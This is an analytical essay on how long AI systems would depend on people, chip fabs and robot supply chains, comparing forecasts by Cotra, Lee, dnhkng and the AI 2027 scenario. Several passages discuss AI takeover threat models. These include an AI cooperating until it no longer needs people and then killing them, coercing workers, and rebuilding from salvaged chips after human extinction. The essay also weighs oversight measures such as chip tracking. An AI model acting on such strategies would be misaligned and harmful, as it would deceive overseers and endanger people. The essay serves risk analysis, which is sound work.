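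Starting from a living cell would probably take fewer rounds of experiments. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes and did not know what 149 of them did. It lived because they had kept the genes it needed and put them into a cell that had working ribosomes. A superintelligence could likewise use know-how stored in cells without understanding all of it, much as Intel copied details of its plants that nobody could explain.

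Ajeya Cotra suggests something like this in her discussion with Lee, saying that AI systems might skip conventional robots by directing laboratory work on small, partly biological replicators. Lee thinks that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but that a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. Modified cells might come much sooner than diamond machines, but their first products would probably be things like fuels, fibres and plastics, and the superintelligence would still need chips from a fab.

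## How long would AI systems depend on people?

Chip plants need engineers, and their suppliers need miners, drivers and electricians. A superintelligence that runs on chips would depend on these people until machines could do all their work. Forecasts of when that might happen range from 2029 to never.

### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wanted a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which some people thought AI had already reached.

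To keep running without people, AI systems would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips, and to replace whatever wore out. To multiply, the systems could at first rewrite their software so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once they could no longer do this, they would need more hardware. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over centuries they would also have to find new materials and energy sources, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

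An AI system might be able to do all this and still not be self-sufficient. If people still ran the power stations and few robots existed, the grid could fail before the system had built enough robots to run it. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do.

In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls machines "adequate" in an industry once they can produce anything at all without people, however slowly. Farming has never got that far, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody worked the land. But a population of machines that was only just adequate might still die out, because its equipment would wear out faster than it could make more. Suppose an industry adds new equipment each year equal to a fraction q of what it has, while a fraction w wears out. If output falls by a fraction h when all the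 people leave, the stock of equipment keeps growing only if

(1 − h) × q > w.

If q is 0.5 and w is 0.2, the industry can lose almost 60 per cent of its output and still grow. A fast-growing industry could therefore become self-sufficient while people were still doing a lot of useful work in it, although today's industry would lose all its output without them.

### Four forecasts

Cotra and Lee each gave dates in their discussion, and dnhkng gave a minimum in the essay on the "silicon leash", AI's dependence on chips that only people can make. The earliest date comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about how AI might develop.

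| Forecaster | When AI stops needing people | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Possibly by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 | AI becomes much more capable while companies automate physical work |
| Lee | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never | Robots need better hands and longer working lives, and people remain useful for the last few tasks |
| dnhkng | At least 10–20 years after a superintelligence appears | Nobody can quickly replace the chip suppliers, and know-how comes only from willing workers |
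| *AI 2027* | Late 2029 | AI directs paid workers from 2028, investors spend trillions and governments waive regulations |

These forecasts start from different dates. Cotra and Lee counted from 2026, so Lee's median falls around 2076. dnhkng counts from the arrival of superintelligence, expected between 2030 and 2035, so people would remain necessary until at least 2040 to 2055. Cotra and Lee disagree by much more than a few years. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by 2036, while Lee gives it less than a one-in-ten chance by 2046.

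In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, and displaced workers move there for very high pay. An AI system uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect a similar stage of AI-directed labour before robot factories. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, but it grows faster because it can buy from the human economy and strip it for parts. By late 2029, people realise that they are obsolete. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, which assumes that it no longer needs people by then.

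When Kokotajlo published the scenario, his median date for superintelligence was 2027. By September 2025, when he recorded an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he had moved it to 2029, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI progress would stall for a long time. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, which he founded, brought his median for a fully automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. These changes concern software. In the interview he still expected a robot economy within months of superintelligence, which is where he and Lee disagree.

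### Robots, learning and incentives

Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts there would be enough suitable robot bodies. Once a working prototype has all the human abilities that matter, he expects another ten to twenty years to pass before the world has 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extend the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that such growth is fairly predictable once it begins, but thought it would be harder to predict when the robots would become durable enough to be worth buying.

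Past growth in robot production gives some idea of how long the scale-up might take. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that robot production has doubled about every three years on average, and estimated that humanoid production is currently limited to around 500,000 a year. The table shows roughly how many years manufacturers would need to make 100 million robots in total, if none wore out.

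| Robots made in the first year | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 12 | 31 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 17 |

Lee's estimate of ten to twenty years therefore looks reasonable even if output doubles annually. Manufacturers made about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but Lee doesn't think today's models are good enough to count as the start of the trend. Cotra's ten years would be enough if production started near Denain and Rivière's ceiling, doubled more than once a year, or did not have to reach 100 million. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 24 times that ceiling, though some might be simpler machines than humanoids. Kokotajlo replies that a rich company with a superintelligence would buy car factories and convert them, as governments did in wartime. He still expects making the robots to take longer than teaching them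 to work.

Lee and Kokotajlo both compare robots with aircraft but draw opposite conclusions. Lee points out that engineers still cannot build anything that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch, so a machine equal to the human body might need a technology nobody has yet. Kokotajlo replies, in effect, that planes became useful without being able to heal themselves as birds do. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger than Lee's for a new factory designed around robots, but weaker for old mines and cable ducts, which people built for human bodies.

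Cotra's dates also depend on how quickly AI learns. In *Planned Obsolescence* she expects AI systems to be just able to do AI research on their own within a couple of years. About two years after that, she thinks, losing the AI systems would hurt the research more than losing the people, and within another year the research would go better without people. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills from far less data than current systems need. Automating mines and fabs would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate.

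This is the least well supported step in her forecast. In AI research, a program can run a test and score the result within minutes or hours, while each batch on a chip line takes three months. Systems could therefore become very good at AI research without becoming good at learning from a chip line. But if they did become as data-efficient as she expects, many of the difficulties Lee sees with unrecorded know-how would shrink.

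dnhkng expects chipmaking know-how to be much harder to acquire. The essay's main evidence is that Samsung uses the same lithography machines as TSMC and has a comparable research budget, but has not matched TSMC's results since it began trying in 2018 or 2019. By dnhkng's figures, TSMC's yield on 3-nanometre chips was above 90 per cent in 2025, while Samsung's was around 50 per cent. The comparison is good evidence that an outsider cannot buy everything it needs to know. It is weaker evidence of dependence, since an AI system with Samsung's yield could make as many working chips as TSMC by processing 1.8 times as many wafers.

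The minimum of ten to twenty years is also hard to derive from the essay's evidence. dnhkng cites the years and the more than €6 billion that ASML spent developing its extreme ultraviolet machines, but a superintelligence with ASML's cooperation could start with working machines and their designs.

More of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from their views of companies' motives. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay this by more than a couple of years, since the industry adopts technology quickly and AI companies could buy suppliers that moved too slowly. Lee thinks companies would often find it cheaper to keep a person for the last 1 per cent of a job than to automate it.

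dnhkng argues that buying suppliers would not be quick. A new plant for processing rare earths takes seven to ten years to build, and a chipmaker takes two or three years to approve a new source of chemicals. Many suppliers also depend on customers in other industries. A company that makes light-sensitive coatings for chips might close that line if carmakers and phone makers stopped buying, even if AI companies still wanted some.

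The essay predicts such a collapse because office workers would lose their jobs to AI before robots could replace manual workers. In dnhkng's model, chip sales fall from $656 billion in 2024 to $334 billion in 2035, and the industry needs about $300 billion a year to survive. The model relies on guesses about how companies and governments would react. So far demand has risen instead, and chip and memory makers can't keep up with orders from AI companies. A collapse would hurt a superintelligence that relied on ordinary markets, but one that directed the economy could keep an essential supplier open at a loss.

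### How many people would AI still need?

Complete self-sufficiency is a very demanding test, because AI systems would fail it if machines couldn't do a single one of the essential jobs. Cotra suggests also asking how many people AI systems need and how skilled those people must be. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She could imagine a later stage in which millions of robots did most of the work and only thousands of people remained, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI systems could direct them.

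Lee also thinks AI could direct willing people in this way a decade or more before robots replaced them, but he expects it to need tens of millions of people, mainly because the work is spread across many places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and do the jobs that robots can't do at a particular mine in Chile.

If a robot needs human help only occasionally but at unpredictable times, keeping one person on site around the clock takes 4.2 workers on 40-hour weeks. dnhkng says that ASML alone has more than 5,000 suppliers. If each had one such site, they would need more than 21,000 workers, not counting those at mines, power stations or the fabs themselves. Still more people would have to provide these workers with food, housing and medical care.

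A superintelligence could reduce the number by choosing simpler designs, dropping suppliers it could do without and putting its plants close together. If it kept spares, it could also leave a broken machine for a week until a travelling repair crew arrived. Companies have spread their suppliers around the world because that was cheap, so the suppliers are more spread out than they need to be. But moving the plants would take years of construction, and mines have to stay where the ore is.

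Nobody has worked out how many people AI systems would need. Cotra proposes a study of the whole supply chain, repeated over time, that would start with how much of the work at TSMC and in power stations is already automated. It would have to record workers' skills as well as their number, because specialists such as the makers of lithography mirrors are hard to replace.

### Rebuilding from salvage

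All these forecasts assume that AI systems need something like modern industry. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes considers a superintelligence that needs very little computing power. In the comments, he and a reader argued about whether such a system could survive if civilisation collapsed.

The reader thought power grids would fail within days and generators within weeks or months, so the AI would lose electricity long before it could make robots or chips. Rebuilding might take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because easily reached resources would be scarcer and the AI would have little computing power.

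Byrnes asked the reader to imagine that everyone had died and one AI system remained. It was as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, ran on a single chip, and had an off-grid solar panel and two robots it could operate remotely. The robots would collect more chips and panels, and each chip and panel together would run another copy of the AI. The robots would also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. Byrnes thought the AI could find hundreds of millions of chips in homes and data centres. Graphics chips reportedly last for decades, and solar panels can last 30 years.

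Restarting chip production would take a long time, but Byrnes thought it could be much simpler than today's industry, which has developed to make chips cheaply. Existing machines that draw very fine circuits with a beam of electrons are far easier to build than ASML's machines, but they are so slow that the AI would need warehouses with millions of them. A human company would never make money this way, but the AI could still do it because it would not need to make a profit.

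The reader had overlooked the assumption that the panel worked without the grid. After granting that assumption, the reader agreed that the AI could rebuild its supply chains, though "painfully and slowly".

Suppose the robots found 300 million chips and 5 per cent of those still working failed each year. About 23 million would still work after 50 years, so the AI would have decades to restart production. A harder requirement is that each copy of the AI be able to run on one chip or a few. If each copy needed 1,000 chips with fast connections between them, the robots would first have to secure and power a data centre. They would also have to be able to repair their own motors. Byrnes noted that, for about $20,000, students have built fingerless robots that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control, but rebuilding a worn gearbox is harder.

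Nobody would be left to ask for help, as in Lee's thought experiment about the chip industry. Byrnes makes a good case that a few robots and a very efficient AI might survive, but gives little reason to expect a quick recovery. An AI that wanted to keep growing would lose a great deal by destroying the industry it relied on, even if it survived.

### Dependence and power

An AI system that needs people to keep it running would destroy itself if it killed everyone. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly for this reason. Dependence makes an AI less likely to cause human extinction deliberately, but only if the AI wants to survive and knows how much it needs people.

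This dependence is a much weaker limit on power. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. The systems could pay, persuade or coerce them. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers without having to obey them. In the exchange under his essay, Byrnes pointed out that Stalin became a dictator with only human abilities. The reader answered that Stalin was willing to wait a long time and took over a society that already had industry, with others handling the logistics. That is a fair objection to a takeover within days, but Stalin's case also shows that a ruler can gain control without replacing the people he needs.

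In *AI 2027*, the AI systems gain control while they still depend on people. They run factories with well-paid human workers and win over governments and the media, and they kill people only after they no longer need them.

dnhkng is more optimistic, arguing that neither side could safely turn on the other. A superintelligence that seized the fabs by force would lose the know-how of engineers who refused to help, and some might sabotage the plants. Even constant surveillance would not reveal why an experienced engineer felt that something was wrong with a batch. These are good reasons for an AI to treat skilled workers well. They do not give those workers much say over what it does with the chips, since many people work willingly for employers whose plans they know little about.

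Refusing to work gives people leverage only if enough of them refuse together. Suppose 20,000 people can do an essential job and the AI needs 5,000 of them. More than three-quarters would have to refuse before the AI ran short. As machines took over more of the work, the number of people it needed would fall and a strike would become harder to win. Cotra adds that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough.

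The main argument for taking comfort from AI systems' dependence on people is that it gives people time. A system that needs more chips or robots has to get them in the physical world, where people may notice and stop it. In the exchange with Byrnes, the reader argued that this makes safeguards inside AI companies more useful, because a system that cannot survive outside their data centres would gain little by escaping and risk a lot if caught. Having several years rather than a few weeks to discover and fix a problem could also matter greatly. Cotra suggests that people could watch for AI systems moving towards self-sufficiency.

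Governments could also regulate AI through this same narrow supply chain. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that tracking where most advanced chips are, and whether they are switched on, would be relatively easy. Determining what the chips are computing without exposing secrets needs more research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal of this kind, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly because neither trusts the other enough to slow down alone.

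A period of dependence helps only if people use it to make AI safer. They could instead spend it removing the dependence. Cotra expects companies to automate chipmaking as fast as they can for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI planning to turn on people would have good reason to cooperate in the meantime, and in *AI 2027* people trust the AI more with each week that passes without incident. People might also come to rely on AI for power, medicine or defence, so that switching it off would cause serious harm.

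It would be hard to tell when the dependence had ended. Cotra expects a period in which many robots are at work, people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody knows whether the robots could keep production going without them. The direct test would be to send everyone home and see whether production continued, but no chipmaker would have a good reason to try it.
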